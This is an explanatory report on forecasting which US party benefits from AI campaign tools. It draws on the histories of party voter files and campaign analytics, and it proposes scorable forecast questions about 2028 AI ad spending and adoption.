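# Forecasting which US party gains from AI campaign tools, using the record of earlier campaign technology

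## What campaign technology is and what a forecast of the party gap must predict

Campaign technology is the databases, software and communication tools that candidates and parties use to win elections. The two major US parties have rarely adopted a new tool at the same speed. Republicans led early on centralised voter records, and Democrats later led on statistical modelling and online fundraising. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, campaigns in both parties have added generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. In the 2026 cycle, the two years leading to that year's federal general election, Republicans used some of these tools much more than Democrats did, especially in advertising. To forecast which party gains from this, a forecaster first has to define "gains", which takes some knowledge of how campaigns work.

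### The work of a campaign

A campaign finds its likely supporters, persuades people who might vote for either side, gets supporters to vote, and raises the money that pays for the rest.

To find supporters, a campaign starts with a voter file, a database of registered voters that parties and firms build from public records and supplement with commercial and campaign data. The public records show who registered and who voted in past elections, but not which candidates they voted for. Campaigns then use analytics, meaning statistical models and experiments, to decide whom to contact, how and with what message. A typical model gives each voter one score for how likely they are to support the candidate and another for how likely they are to vote. Campaigns send volunteers to the doors of people who score high on support and low on turnout, aim persuasive ads at people with middling support scores,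 and don't contact firm opponents.

Campaigns persuade voters mostly through television, online ads, mail, phone calls and doorstep conversations. To raise turnout, they use many of the same channels closer to election day, along with canvassing apps that show volunteers which doors to try. They raise money from large donors and through online donation platforms that many campaigns share, ActBlue for Democrats and WinRed for Republicans. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that sending the right message to the right person takes a great deal of labour and expertise, and that campaigns still sometimes pick the wrong person. Vendors market AI tools as a way to save that labour.

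### Why knowledge outlives the campaign

Most campaigns lose their staff and close their offices after election day. They still exist legally for a while, and a winner can keep part of the fundraising operation going, but a loser cannot accept new money without filing for another federal office, according to Roll Call's *Campaigns Don't Shut Down When the Election Is Over* (2018).

What the staff learned outlasts the campaign because each campaign belongs to a party network, made up of the party committees, campaigns, vendors, donors and allied groups that work for one side. The national committees stay open between elections. Each side also has a firm that maintains its tools and databases after a presidential race ends, NGP VAN for the Democrats and the Data Trust for the Republicans, according to AdExchanger, a trade publication on advertising technology. AdExchanger's *After A Shocking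 Election, Will Data-Driven Campaigners Change Their Game?* reports that before 2016 Democrats put their money into one shared platform while Republicans preferred competing firms.

Staff also carry campaign technology from one election to the next. In *Prototype Politics*, Kreiss (2016) traced the careers of 629 technology, digital, data and analytics staff who worked on presidential campaigns between 2004 and 2012. After Barack Obama won re-election in 2012, his chief analytics officer, Dan Wagner, founded the firm Civis Analytics, which went on to serve other Democratic clients. More than a third of the campaign's 54-person analytics team joined him. By May 2014, 65 Democratic staff members had founded 67 firms and organisations, compared with 14 Republicans who had founded 15. A firm can also license its tools to campaigns and reinvest the fees, which Bryan Whitaker, director of technology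 at the Democratic National Committee (DNC) in the 2012 cycle, understood the committee could not do.

Campaigns don't pass on all of their technology. Ron Schnell, who ran technology for Senator Rand Paul's presidential campaign, told AdExchanger that the more work goes into a political product, the less other buyers may want it.

Many AI tools, however, come from outside the network. General-purpose tools, such as chatbots and video generators, are sold to anyone, while party-specific tools depend on one party's data or are sold only to its side. Kreiss stresses that campaigns could not buy the parties' databases off the shelf or assemble them quickly, whereas a campaign can subscribe to a chatbot in minutes. A lead in general-purpose tools should therefore be easier for the other party to copy, although nobody has yet observed such a lead from start to finish.

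### AI tools, sorted by job

Researchers have sorted these tools in several ways. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) includes deceptive uses in its list, such as astroturfing, the posting of fake messages that seem to come from supporters. Sorting the tools by campaign task is more useful for forecasting, because a party can lead in one task and trail in another.

**Drafting and research.** The Democratic fundraising firm Authentic has AI draft a donation email as soon as news breaks, according to Shuham (2026), *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*. Both parties routinely use AI for this kind of work. In a survey of 68 campaign professionals, about two-thirds used AI for research and news monitoring and only 23 percent for voter targeting, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using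 AI*.

**Images and video.** In April 2026 a Republican super PAC, a political committee that can raise unlimited sums, released an ad against Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Ohio. *Secret weapon or 'slopaganda'?* (Shuham, 2026) describes the ad, in which a lifelike AI version of Brown overstays a birthday party, stabs at the leftover cake and pockets a noisemaker.

**Simulated voters.** Some campaigns question AI characters in place of real people. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) described focus groups of hundreds or thousands of these characters, each with an age, a religion and a regional identity. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* reported that Republican campaigns have used Aaru, a company that models an area's voters with AI agents that staff can poll about a candidate or an ad.

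**Donor selection.** The National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republican senators, uses AI to identify new small donors, its spokesperson told Axios.

**Texting and calling.** Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for the House in West Virginia, had AI chatbots text voters before the November 2026 election. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), the campaign gives a language model approved material and instructions for engaging voters, and the model then holds up to thousands of conversations a day and records what people care about. AI calling came earlier but has spread less. *Promise and Peril* (Jackson and Harper, 2025) reports that Shamaine Daniels, a Pennsylvania candidate, used a fully synthetic phone caller in the 2024 cycle.

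**Coding and data analysis.** DNC staff use Google's Gemini to write code and analyse data. The committee bars them from using ChatGPT and Claude.

One newer campaign job, tracking what chatbots tell voters who ask about a candidate, has no older counterpart. CampSight, a tool from the progressive group Run for Something, does this and advises the campaign on how to improve the answers. About 200 campaigns, some of them for school boards, were using it in October 2026.

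### Diffusion and lag

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population of users over time. The share of a party's campaigns that use a tool usually follows an S-shaped curve. It stays nearly flat while a few enthusiasts experiment, then rises steeply once staff move between campaigns, vendors bundle the tool with things campaigns already buy, and managers see rivals using it. It levels off when almost every campaign that wants the tool has it.

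Each party has its own curve. The lag is the time one party takes to reach the level of use the other has already reached, shown by the horizontal distance between the curves. The adoption gap is the difference on a given date in how many campaigns use the tool, or how much they use it, shown by the vertical distance. The same lag produces a wider gap when use grows faster. Suppose use in both parties climbs from 20 to 80 percent in one year, with one party six months behind. In the middle of the climb, the gap is 30 percentage points. If the same climb takes six years, a six-month lag produces a gap of only 5 points. A wide gap in one year may therefore come from a short lag during rapid growth, and it can close quickly.

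Scholars have disagreed about how long a party that falls behind in campaign technology can be expected to take to catch up. Bruce Bimber, whom Kreiss quotes, argued that presidential campaigns have so much money that rivals soon match any innovation, as they did with radio, television and direct mail. Kreiss answered that the Democratic advantage in data and digital work had lasted through two presidential cycles.

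### Three different things to predict

"The Republicans are ahead on AI" could mean that more of their campaigns use it, that their tools are better, or that it wins them votes. The adoption gap is the difference between the parties in how many of their campaigns use AI. The capability gap is the difference in what their tools, data and staff can do. The vote effect is the change in votes caused by a campaign activity or by a gap between the parties.

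These can differ widely. In a hypothetical race, Ames and Boyd are running for governor in a state where two million people vote.

| What happens | Adoption gap | Capability gap | Vote effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames's staff use a chatbot for 90 percent of their emails, Boyd's for 10 percent. The voter data are equally good and the emails read much the same. | Large (80 points) | Small | Near zero |
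| Both campaigns run AI texting all season. Ames has working numbers for 80 percent of voters, Boyd for 40 percent. Hardly anyone changes their mind over a text. | None | Large | Near zero |
| Both send equal numbers of AI reminders to vote, from equally good data. Ames's supporters tend to forget elections and Boyd's do not. The reminders add 30,000 votes for Ames and 5,000 for Boyd. | None | None | Large (a net 25,000 votes, or 1.25 percent of the total) |

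The reminders are the difficult case for a forecaster because a party can gain from a tool that both sides use equally well, and the other side cannot remove that gain by catching up.

The 2026 elections supplied real cases of the same separation. Simulated polls were in use, but Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* found that in 14 Senate races they typically missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for averages of ordinary polls. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the answer. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) was written after heavy Republican losses. Those losses alone cannot show how the ads affected the vote, because nobody can observe how the same candidates would have done without the ads.

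### Late, or unwilling

A party can trail its rival in adopting a campaign tool because it is slow or because it has decided against the tool, and the two cases call for different forecasts. A slow party eventually uses the tool about as much as its rival. If a party has decided against it, its use of the tool levels off low and stays there as long as its reasons hold.

Republicans were late on data and digital campaigning after 2004. In Kreiss's account, the party largely stagnated after George W. Bush's re-election and began to change only when Mitt Romney lost the 2012 election, which Republicans believed they should have won. In 2026, Democrats were mostly unwilling to use AI video. An ad for James Talarico, the party's Senate candidate in Texas, carried the line "Made by humans, not AI." A National Democratic Training Committee course taught candidates to use AI for other work but advised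 them against making fake videos of opponents. The picture is more mixed for everyday uses of AI. Axios described Democratic operatives who held back because they worried about privacy and their own jobs, which looks more like slowness than strategy.

A party's refusal to use a tool can end abruptly. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, said in Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) that the main restraint on harmful uses in 2024 had been campaigners' belief that voters would punish deepfakes (fabricated images, video or audio of real people), and that this belief was crumbling. A party that changes its mind about a general-purpose tool can buy it the same week, but one that is late in building its own data and staff may need several years to catch up.

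### Putting the question so that it can be settled

The question "Which party will gain from AI?" is too vague to score. A usable question must name a quantity, a source, a date and a threshold, and specify in advance what happens if the source publishes nothing. The size of the party gap depends heavily on the quantity chosen. Republican-affiliated groups produced 90 percent of the AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). But Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, ran detection software over candidates' websites, emails and posts on X from 2023 to 2025 and found only about 5 percent more AI content from Republicans than from Democrats. Detection also doesn't capture all AI use, since 48 percent of the 129 candidates who reported paying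 for AI tools had no detectable AI content.

Two questions on adoption, asked together, get round part of the problem:

- Will Republican candidates and groups account for more than two-thirds of spending on AI-generated campaign ads in the 2028 cycle, by the last estimate that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, publishes before 31 March 2029?
- In the first survey by the American Association of Political Consultants after 1 January 2028 that reports daily AI use by party, will the Republican share exceed the Democratic share by at least 10 percentage points?

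Each question is void if the organisation it relies on publishes no such figure by 31 March 2029. The answer to both would have been yes on the 2026 figures. If the ad gap stays wide while the gap in daily use closes, Democrats were choosing not to use one tool but had caught up on the rest.

Capability is harder to measure. One rough marker is the review that a losing party sometimes publishes. The Republican review of the 2012 election conceded that Democrats had "the clear edge on new media and ground game." But Kreiss warns that parties prefer explanations of defeat that they can act on. Election returns can't show whether a forecast of the vote effect was right, so the forecast has to be a number, in percentage points, that later field experiments could contradict.

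The forecaster first uses past cases (voter files, analytics and fundraising platforms) to work out how long leads last and what ends them. The next step is to estimate the size of the AI gap in 2026 and its value in votes, and only then to give probabilities for 2028 and 2030. The same timetable helps locate the governance window, the period when a use is clear enough to write a rule about but not yet so entrenched that its users can block the rule.

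## The first past case: voter files

The voter file is the oldest of the three campaign technologies whose history can guide an AI forecast. Republicans led at first, with a national voter file in use by 2002. Democrats matched it by about 2008 and then moved ahead, and Republicans spent much of the next decade trying to catch up. To judge how large these leads were, a forecaster needs to know what goes into a voter file and which parts a rival can copy.

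### How campaigns make and use a voter file

A voter file starts with the registration lists that election officials keep. Before 2002 these were hard to combine, because states kept records differently and some had no statewide list. After the disputed 2000 presidential election, Congress passed the 2002 Help America Vote Act, which required each state to keep a single computerised list. The deadline was 1 January 2006, according to electionline's *Statewide Databases*, and only North Dakota, which does not register voters, was exempt. About half of American adults live in states whose lists also record each voter's party registration.

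A party or a firm then merges the state lists and compares them with the much larger databases that credit bureaus and consumer-data companies keep on nearly all adults. It adds phone numbers, household details and buying habits to each record, and adds people who have not registered. Matching the records is difficult because names and addresses differ slightly between sources, and election officials have no uniform way of telling each other when a voter moves to another state.

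*Commercial Voter Files and the Study of U.S. Politics* (Igielnik, Keeter and colleagues, 2018) tested the files of five vendors. Each vendor received the names, addresses and other details of nearly 4,000 members of a Pew Research Center survey panel and tried to find them in its file. The vendors matched between 50 and 79 percent of the panel, and 91 percent appeared in at least one file. People who had moved in the past year were the hardest to find, and only 14 percent of them appeared in all five. The study also compared the files with what panel members had said about themselves. On average, the files had the right party for 67 percent of people and the right race or ethnicity for 79 percent. Education was missing or wrong for 48 percent, and income for 63 percent.

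Analysts then survey a sample of voters, work out which characteristics go with supporting the candidate or turning out, and use those characteristics to score everyone else in the file, often from 1 to 100. Turnout scores worked fairly well in the Pew test. Registered voters on the panel favoured Hillary Clinton by 7 points before the 2016 election. Applying the vendors' turnout scores cut her lead to between 3 and 5 points, closer to the 2 points by which she won the national popular vote.

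Finally, campaigns add what they learn from voters. The New York State Democratic Party's *VoteBuilder* explains that campaigns use the party's system to decide whom to talk to, and that the system saves what they collect from canvassing, phone calls and events. After several elections, the party has a history of what individual voters told its volunteers, which the other party can't buy from a data broker.

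### What public records leave out

In *Hacking the Electorate*, Hersh examined campaign databases and surveyed thousands of the people who use them. He found that even sophisticated campaigns learn about voters mainly from public records, and that commercial data improve their predictions comparatively little. He illustrates this with Barack Obama's efforts to turn out voters under 25 in 2008 and 2012. Nearly every state makes registered voters' ages public, so the campaign could identify a twenty-year-old woman in rural Ohio. Education and opinions on gay marriage were also correlated with support for Obama, but the campaign did not use them to choose whom to visit, because no record listed them for individual voters and it had no good substitute.

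State law determines much of what a campaign can learn about voters. In a chapter of the book, *The Policy Roots of Elite Perceptions* (2015), Hersh argues that politicians shape registration records to be useful in campaigns. For example, officials checking eligibility need to know only whether a person is at least 18, but the public record gives campaigns the voter's age. Where a state registers voters by party, a campaign can identify individual partisans. Elsewhere it relies on precinct results or a vendor's model, which Hersh found produce a different picture of the electorate. The Pew researchers were somewhat more positive about the models, judging them reasonably accurate even in states without party registration.

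Both parties can get the same public records, so neither can build a lasting lead on the records alone. A party gets ahead by cleaning and merging them better, giving campaigns software they will use, and collecting more canvass results. All three depend heavily on how the party organises itself.

### The Republican lead, 2002 to 2004

The Republican National Committee's (RNC) *Data Guide for County Parties* dates the committee's first national voter file to 1992. Kreiss (2011), in *Wiring the Party*, puts the start in the mid-1990s, as does a PC World report quoted in Mandate Media's *GOP Voter Vault Outsourced India* (2004). Campaign workers had no practical way to use the data until Voter Vault, a web-based system that was ready for the field in 2002. The RNC hired a Seattle firm to build it about two years before the 2002 elections, and the firm passed the work to a subcontractor in India.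 By its own account, the RNC began adding consumer data in 2001 and grouping similar voters into segments in 2003.

Kreiss attributes the Republicans' early start to the party's structure. The party had a strong national organisation and long experience with direct mail, which requires good central lists. Democratic state parties were more independent, and each kept its own file in its own format.

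In 2002 and 2004 the Republicans combined their lists with the "72-hour" turnout programme that Karl Rove, George W. Bush's adviser, developed with Ken Mehlman. The Christian Science Monitor's *In campaigns' last hours, a get-out-the-vote contest*, published before the 2006 midterms, credited the programme with helping Republicans hold the House and Senate in both elections. That is a reporter's judgement about the whole turnout operation, not the database alone. CBS News' *DNC Blunts GOP Microtargeting Lead* reports that in Florida in 2004, for example, the party used consumer records to find regular churchgoers who were not Republicans, and a group of Hispanic mothers who especially liked Bush's education law, No Child Left Behind.

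The DNC had a national database by then too, but it worked badly. Its voter file was called Datamart, though people often called both it and its sister system Demzilla. Jaquith's *Demzilla Downfall* (2006) describes 170 million records in software so slow that the party had effectively abandoned it by late 2005. Ben Self, who became the DNC's technology director in 2005, told Computerwoche (*Parties look to IT for election edge*) that the Colorado list had contained more names than the state had people. Some Florida voters were listed as living in the city of "Fort" in the state of "Lauderdale". According to the Christian Science Monitor, some state teams could not open their files until days before the election. In 2004, then, the parties had almost no adoption gap in national voter files but a large capability gap.

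### The Democratic rebuild, 2005 to 2008

The software that Democrats eventually adopted began in Iowa in 2002, when Senator Tom Harkin and Governor Tom Vilsack were both running for re-election and wanted to avoid canvassing the same voters twice. Mark Sullivan, their data consultant, and the programmer Steve Adler built them a shared online voter file and founded the Voter Activation Network, or VAN. Vendors at the time usually kept control of the data they sold, but Kreiss recounts that Sullivan and Adler agreed to give the state's Democratic Party ownership after the election. Because VAN owned no data, they designed software that could take in any state's file, whatever its format. Eleven states were using it going into the 2004 elections.

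Howard Dean became DNC chairman in February 2005 and made a national voter file a priority. State parties distrusted the national committee, and Self was told to let them shout at him for an hour at their first meeting. He then offered to have the DNC clean and supplement their data and pay for the databases and software if they shared their files. The state parties kept formal ownership and could charge candidates a fixed price for access. Forty-five states signed within six months. Kreiss puts the cost at about $6 million, while the Christian Science Monitor reported an $8 million overhaul.

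After the 2006 midterms the DNC asked for bids to build one interface for the whole country, and in February 2007 it chose VAN, which by then worked with 25 state parties. All the major Democratic presidential candidates used the result, VoteBuilder, in 2008. A field organiser could move from one state to another without learning a new system, and the long primary between Obama and Clinton added hundreds of thousands of voter contacts to the shared file.

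Some Democrats had not waited for Dean. Harold Ickes, a former aide to Bill Clinton who had lost the contest for DNC chairman, led a separate database project that became the firm Catalist, as Computerwoche's *Dems Score with Better Data* recounts. Ickes called it a vote of "no confidence" in the DNC's effort. Democrats therefore also had two national databases, but the duplication did less harm than it might have because VAN's software worked with either one.

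People on both Democratic projects were already claiming success after the 2006 elections, though the DNC had only piloted its file in six states that year. In Montana, one of the six, the DNC's models added about 15,000 people to the list of likely supporters of Jon Tester, who unseated a Republican senator. CBS News reported in 2008 that Democrats had "come close to parity". A senior RNC analyst, speaking anonymously, replied that nobody could catch up that quickly, given how many mistakes the Republicans had made over the years. Kreiss concludes that the Democrats had overtaken the Republicans by the 2008 presidential campaign. His account draws on more than fifty interviews but focuses on the Democrats, so it is stronger on what they built than on what Republicans had by then.

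### The Republican answers after 2010

The RNC's voter file was still large but had not kept up with newer consumer data. In 2011 a group that included Mike Duncan, a former RNC chairman, founded a private company, Data Trust, to fill the gap. According to the Federal Election Commission's *First General Counsel's Report*, written after a Democratic-aligned group filed a complaint, the RNC licensed parts of its voter list to the company in return for improvements of equal value. Data Trust's clients, which include outside groups such as American Crossroads, pay for the data and must send back corrections and anything new they learn from voters. Data Trust adds this to its file without showing who collected it. Republican groups can therefore benefit from each other's canvassing without discussing strategy, which matters because federal law limits coordination between candidates and outside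 spenders. The commission's lawyers recommended finding no violation.

Catalist was the acknowledged model for Data Trust, according to a news report quoted in Hot Air's *Republicans are wooing the wired* (2014). The billionaire industrialists Charles and David Koch financed a separate Republican-leaning data operation, Themis. Their network also backed i360, which sells voter data, models and software.

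GOP Data Trust told the commission that after Mitt Romney lost in 2012, its board decided its products had to eliminate the advantage Democrats held through Catalist and VAN. But its agreement with the RNC expired in March 2013, and the two sides took a year to settle on a replacement. A planned merger with Liberty Works, a new competitor, fell through, after which Data Trust took over Liberty Works' California office and hired some of its engineers. Meanwhile, the RNC rebuilt its own tools. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Election Tech Tuesday* (2014) describes a new file, OneData, with 18 years of voter-contact history, and a scoring system that ranked people by how likely they were to vote.

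Data Trust and i360 agreed in August 2014 to exchange data, but the wider partnership did not last. Political Wire's *RNC in Fight with Koch Brothers over Voter Data* (2015), quoting the Washington Post, reported that the Koch network's data-sharing deal with the party had expired and that campaigns were turning to the Koch system because it seemed easier to use. According to Mediaite, the RNC's chief of staff called it "very dangerous and wrong" to let a few wealthy people control the data. Data Trust and i360 struck a new deal in July 2015.

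### One shared system or several

The most likely explanation for the different outcomes is timing. In 2005, Democrats had just lost an election in which their database failed, so state parties had a reason to accept the DNC's offer, and VAN was already spreading among them. Republicans never had a comparable failure, and their national file worked well enough that the party kept it. When it fell behind, investors built alternatives outside the party, each with its own clients and reasons to stay independent.

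A shared system leaves rivals exposed to each other. At the end of 2015, a fault in the Democratic database let staff for Senator Bernie Sanders see the Clinton campaign's data while the two were competing for the presidential nomination. The Sanders campaign briefly lost access. AdExchanger's *Why Data-Driven Political Marketing Is Easier For Dems* presented the episode as evidence of a Democratic strength, since the losing candidate's data would help the nominee in the general election.

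Dependence on one supplier has caused more trouble. Campaigns & Elections' *The Progressive Group Hunting for a New Voter Contact System* reported that the private equity firm Apax Partners bought NGP VAN, as the company is now called, in 2021, and that layoffs followed. In the last months of the 2024 campaign, Democrats scrambled to keep the system running under heavy use, although the company's general manager said there had been no stability or downtime problems. The Connector's *Why Are We Still Living with VANxiety?*, published in April 2026, reported that Indivisible, a large network of progressive groups, had reviewed the alternatives and stayed because switching would cost too much. The newsletter estimated that getting newer tools ready would cost $10 million, and found nobody offering the money.

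Republicans lost data in 2016, when presidential campaigns that dropped out returned the records they had taken from the RNC but not necessarily the more valuable information they had added, according to AdExchanger's *Trump Beat Data Savvy Rivals Can Still Punch Back*. An RNC spokeswoman disputed that the losing campaigns were unwilling to help. The parties may have tightened their rules since. *Data‐Driven Maintaining* (Baldwin‐Philippi, 2024), which draws on interviews with 15 senior data and digital professionals in 2019 and 2020, reports that both parties now contractually require candidates to add the data they collect to the party's file.

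The two arrangements have also become more alike. The RNC's guide describes one national file that it offers free to state and county parties through two competing interfaces and seven approved apps for calls, texts and canvassing. It leaves out vendors that refuse to share data. The DNC endorsed four new tools in October 2025, in what a DNC spokesperson called its first technology overhaul in nearly 20 years. In 2026 it agreed to share canvass data instantly with Swing Left, a liberal organising group, as NOTUS's *Democrats Are Launching a New Way to Coordinate With Outside Groups* reported. A 2024 Federal Election Commission opinion had made such cooperation possible.

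### The money in 2024

In *2024 Campaign Tech & Digital Spending*, McKenna added up the payments that federal campaigns and committees reported making to voter-data and contact-management vendors in the 2024 cycle. Democrats paid $108 million to NGP VAN and its sister product EveryAction. Republicans paid $11 million, of which $7 million went to Data Trust and $4.3 million to i360.

McKenna warns against reading this as a tenfold Democratic advantage. She estimates that her figures capture about 98 percent of Democratic spending in this category but only about 57 percent of Republican spending. Adjusting for this gives roughly $110 million for Democrats and $19 million for Republicans, still nearly six to one. Even the adjusted figures leave out work that Republicans pay for in other ways, such as through the RNC's own data staff. There is also no public way to compare the vendors' prices.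 Much of the difference may exist because Democrats buy from a supplier what Republicans partly run in-house.

In a survey McKenna cites, taken after the 2024 election, 82 percent of Republican campaign professionals said data made a tactical difference, but only 38 percent said their own data were accurate. She gives no matching figure for Democrats.

### Record card

Nobody has published a side-by-side test of the two parties' files. The Pew researchers came closest, but they kept the vendors anonymous, so readers cannot tell which file was Republican. The dates below are therefore estimates, counted from when campaigns could use a system in the field. Counting from the RNC's first national file would extend the Republican lead to about 15 years, but for most of that time the data played little part in elections.

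The end of the Democratic lead is especially hard to date. AdExchanger's *Democrats Have High Expectations For 2016* reports Democratic vendors still claiming a clear advantage, but they were selling the system they praised. By then the RNC had spent more than $175 million over four years on its models. Baldwin‐Philippi cites a 2019 account that described the DNC's data platform as "crumbling".

| | Republican lead | Democratic lead |
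|---|---|---|
| Began | 2002, when Voter Vault reached the field | 2008, when VoteBuilder served its first presidential election |
| Other side matched it | By 2008 | Between 2016 and 2020 |
| Length | About six years | Eight to twelve years |
| Main evidence | Kreiss's interviews and CBS News' report of near parity, against one RNC analyst's denial | GOP Data Trust's admission that it trailed after 2012, RNC spending before 2016, and the DNC's platform trouble in 2019 |
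| Confidence in the dates | Good for the start, fair for the end (within one cycle) | Fair for the start, poor for the end (possibly two cycles out) |

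## The second past case: analytics teams and experiments

A campaign with a good voter file still has to decide whom to contact, what to say to them, and how to divide its money and volunteers. From about 2008, Democrats led in analytics, meaning the models and experiments that guide those decisions. Republicans had largely caught up on staff and voter scores by 2016, but there is less evidence that they caught up on experiments.

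### Scores, experiments and budgets

Until the mid-2000s, most campaigns assumed that people voted like the rest of their precinct, and predicted turnout by counting how many of the last four general elections a person had voted in. Nickerson and Rogers (2014), in *Political Campaigns and Big Data*, argue that the main obstacle to better predictions was a shortage of people in politics who understood statistics. Using a person's whole voting record, often more than 50 elections, explains about a third more of the variation in turnout than the old count did. Both authors worked on the Democratic side. Nickerson directed experiments for Barack Obama's 2012 campaign, and Rogers co-founded the Analyst Institute, which runs experiments for progressive groups.

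Campaigns now score voters on turnout, support and persuasion. A support score of 70 means that about 70 in every 100 people with that score would prefer the candidate. A person who scores 50 may be undecided, or may have firm views that the model cannot predict.

A persuasion score, which Nickerson and Rogers call a responsiveness score, predicts how much a contact would change what a person does. Analysts can't work this out from the voter file alone, because no record shows how people would have behaved without the contact, so they need a randomised experiment. The campaign mails a leaflet to a random sample of voters, sends nothing to another random sample, and then surveys both. Chance alone decides who gets the leaflet, so a large difference between the two samples' answers was probably caused by the leaflet. Analysts then look for the kinds of people the leaflet influenced most and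 give high scores to similar people in the rest of the file.

Suppose that Ames, the candidate for governor in the earlier example, can make 2,000 home visits and has three groups of voters to choose from. The figures are invented. A voter who switches from Boyd to Ames counts as two votes, because Boyd loses one and Ames gains one.

| Group of 2,000 voters | Support score | Turnout score | Effect of visiting all of them | Ames's net gain |
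|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal supporters | 90 | 95 | Turnout rises 0.5 points: 9 more votes for Ames, 1 for Boyd | 8 votes |
| Supporters who often stay home | 85 | 40 | Turnout rises 5 points: 85 more votes for Ames, 15 for Boyd | 70 votes |
| Regular voters whom the model cannot place | 50 | 90 | Of the 1,800 who vote, 18 switch to Ames | 36 votes |

Ames would gain about 38 votes by spreading the visits at random over the three groups. With support and turnout scores, Ames would send every visit to supporters who often stay home and gain 70. Suppose an experiment then shows that a visit moves half of the third group 3 points towards Ames, but annoys the other half and moves them 1 point towards Boyd. Ames can use 1,000 visits on the half that moves towards Ames, which wins 27 switchers, worth 54 votes. The other 1,000 visits go to supporters who often stay home and add 35 votes, for a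 total of 89. Field experiments on persuasion often find this kind of backlash.

Campaigns can use the same arithmetic to decide how to spend money. Nickerson and Rogers describe a phone bank that spends $4 a call and raises an average of $10, with 60 percent of calls raising nothing. If the campaign used donor scores to cut that share to 30 percent, the average would rise to $17.50. Scores help most when a campaign can reach few people. In another example, targeting triples the votes won by a campaign that can contact a fifth of the electorate, but increases them by only half for one that can contact four-fifths. Small campaigns stood to gain the most from targeting but were the least able to afford analysts.

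### The Analyst Institute and the Obama campaigns

Republicans ran some of the early experiments. The party tested turnout methods in Virginia and New Jersey in 2001, according to *Growth & Opportunity Project* (2013), the Republican National Committee's review of its 2012 defeat. Rick Perry's campaign for governor of Texas randomised its broadcast advertising for three weeks in 2006, according to the journalist Issenberg (2012). Democrats went further in 2007, when liberal consultants and institutions formed the Analyst Institute to run such tests and share the results. People from across the movement came to its monthly lunches.

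One of its first large tests was for the AFL-CIO, the main US federation of trade unions, which wanted to know how best to attack John McCain, the Republican nominee in 2008. The federation mailed Ohio members one of three leaflets and interviewed about 1,000 people in each group. One leaflet criticised McCain's economic policy and another likened him to George W. Bush. About 38 percent of the people who received either of these supported McCain, almost the same as among members who got no mail. In the third leaflet, a union electrician and navy veteran praised McCain's war record before rejecting him as a voice for working families. Support for McCain was 5.6 points lower among its recipients than among members who got no mail, a gap unlikely to be chance with samples of that size. The AFL-CIO then made the third leaflet a central part of its mail nationwide.

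The institute's members next tried to find out which voters had changed their minds. In 2010 EMILY's List, which supports Democratic women, tested two sets of mail on rural independent women in Missouri, where Robin Carnahan was running for the Senate. Among women sent attacks on her opponent, 38.3 percent supported Carnahan, one point more than among those sent a comparison of the two candidates and three points more than among those sent nothing. Nearly all the change came from areas with average household incomes between $37,500 and $45,000. Within days EMILY's List could start picking similar women from the voter file.

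This result is shakier than the AFL-CIO's. The pollsters interviewed 5,912 voters. If each group made up a third of them, the margin of error on a difference between two groups was about 3 points. The gain over no mail was therefore close to the margin of error, and chance could easily explain the one-point gain over the comparison mail. Searching for the most responsive income band also raises the risk of a chance finding. Avi Feller, a former Obama White House aide who had written about political experiments, told Issenberg that analysts who keep checking subgroups will eventually find something.

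Nyhan's *Field experiments in the 2008 campaign* quotes a January 2009 briefing in which Rogers described a "record use" of experiments by Democrats during the 2008 elections. The Service Employees International Union, for example, excluded a random sample of its members in 11 states from all its campaigning. Afterwards, the members it had contacted thought better of Obama and worse of McCain than the excluded members did.

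Obama's own campaign tested web pages, emails and text messages in 2008, but had too little time to run experiments offline. For 2012 it paid the Analyst Institute, apparently $22,000 a month, and an institute analyst worked at its Chicago headquarters. A full test of a piece of mail took about two weeks, including design, printing, delivery and polling. Issenberg could describe the method better than its results because he published his account in May 2012, before the election, and neither the institute nor the campaign would discuss the work.

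The campaign also had to combine its data. The website, field and fundraising staff had usually kept separate records, so a canvasser might not know that someone had already donated online. For the re-election, Obama's staff built Narwhal, a program that merged these records into one database. The database held ten terabytes at the start of the campaign and more than 50 by the end.

Evidence from the Democratic-leaning firm Catalist suggests that other Democrats changed their targeting too. Catalist mapped tens of millions of contacts with Ohio voters over three presidential elections. In 2004 campaigns and allied groups mostly contacted likely Democrats, whether or not they needed a reminder to vote. By 2008 they were concentrating on Democrats with low turnout scores and on regular voters with middling support scores. The 2012 contacts followed the same pattern more consistently, although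 these figures leave out Obama's own campaign and Catalist's clients changed between elections. Nickerson told The Intercept (2015) that nobody can quantify how many votes the better targeting won.

### Orca

Mitt Romney's campaign prepared its own system, Orca, for the 2012 election. Volunteers at polling places were to report who had voted, so that staff could focus on supporters who had not. Orca ran on a single web server and a single application server, according to Dice's *RNC's Para Bellum Labs Faces Toughest Job in Politics* (2014), and it failed on election day.

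Orca and Narwhal, which journalists and campaign staff have often compared, did different jobs. Narwhal supplied data to the whole campaign for months, while Orca had to work for one day. Orca's collapse is good evidence of weak engineering and testing in Romney's campaign, but weak evidence about the quality of his voter scores.

### Counting the staff

Kreiss and his colleagues also measured the gap by counting people. They took the names of campaign staff from Federal Election Commission (FEC) records and from Democracy in Action, a website that documents presidential campaigns, and traced each person's career on LinkedIn. The data cover the Democratic and Republican presidential campaigns of 2004, 2008 and 2012, including the primaries.

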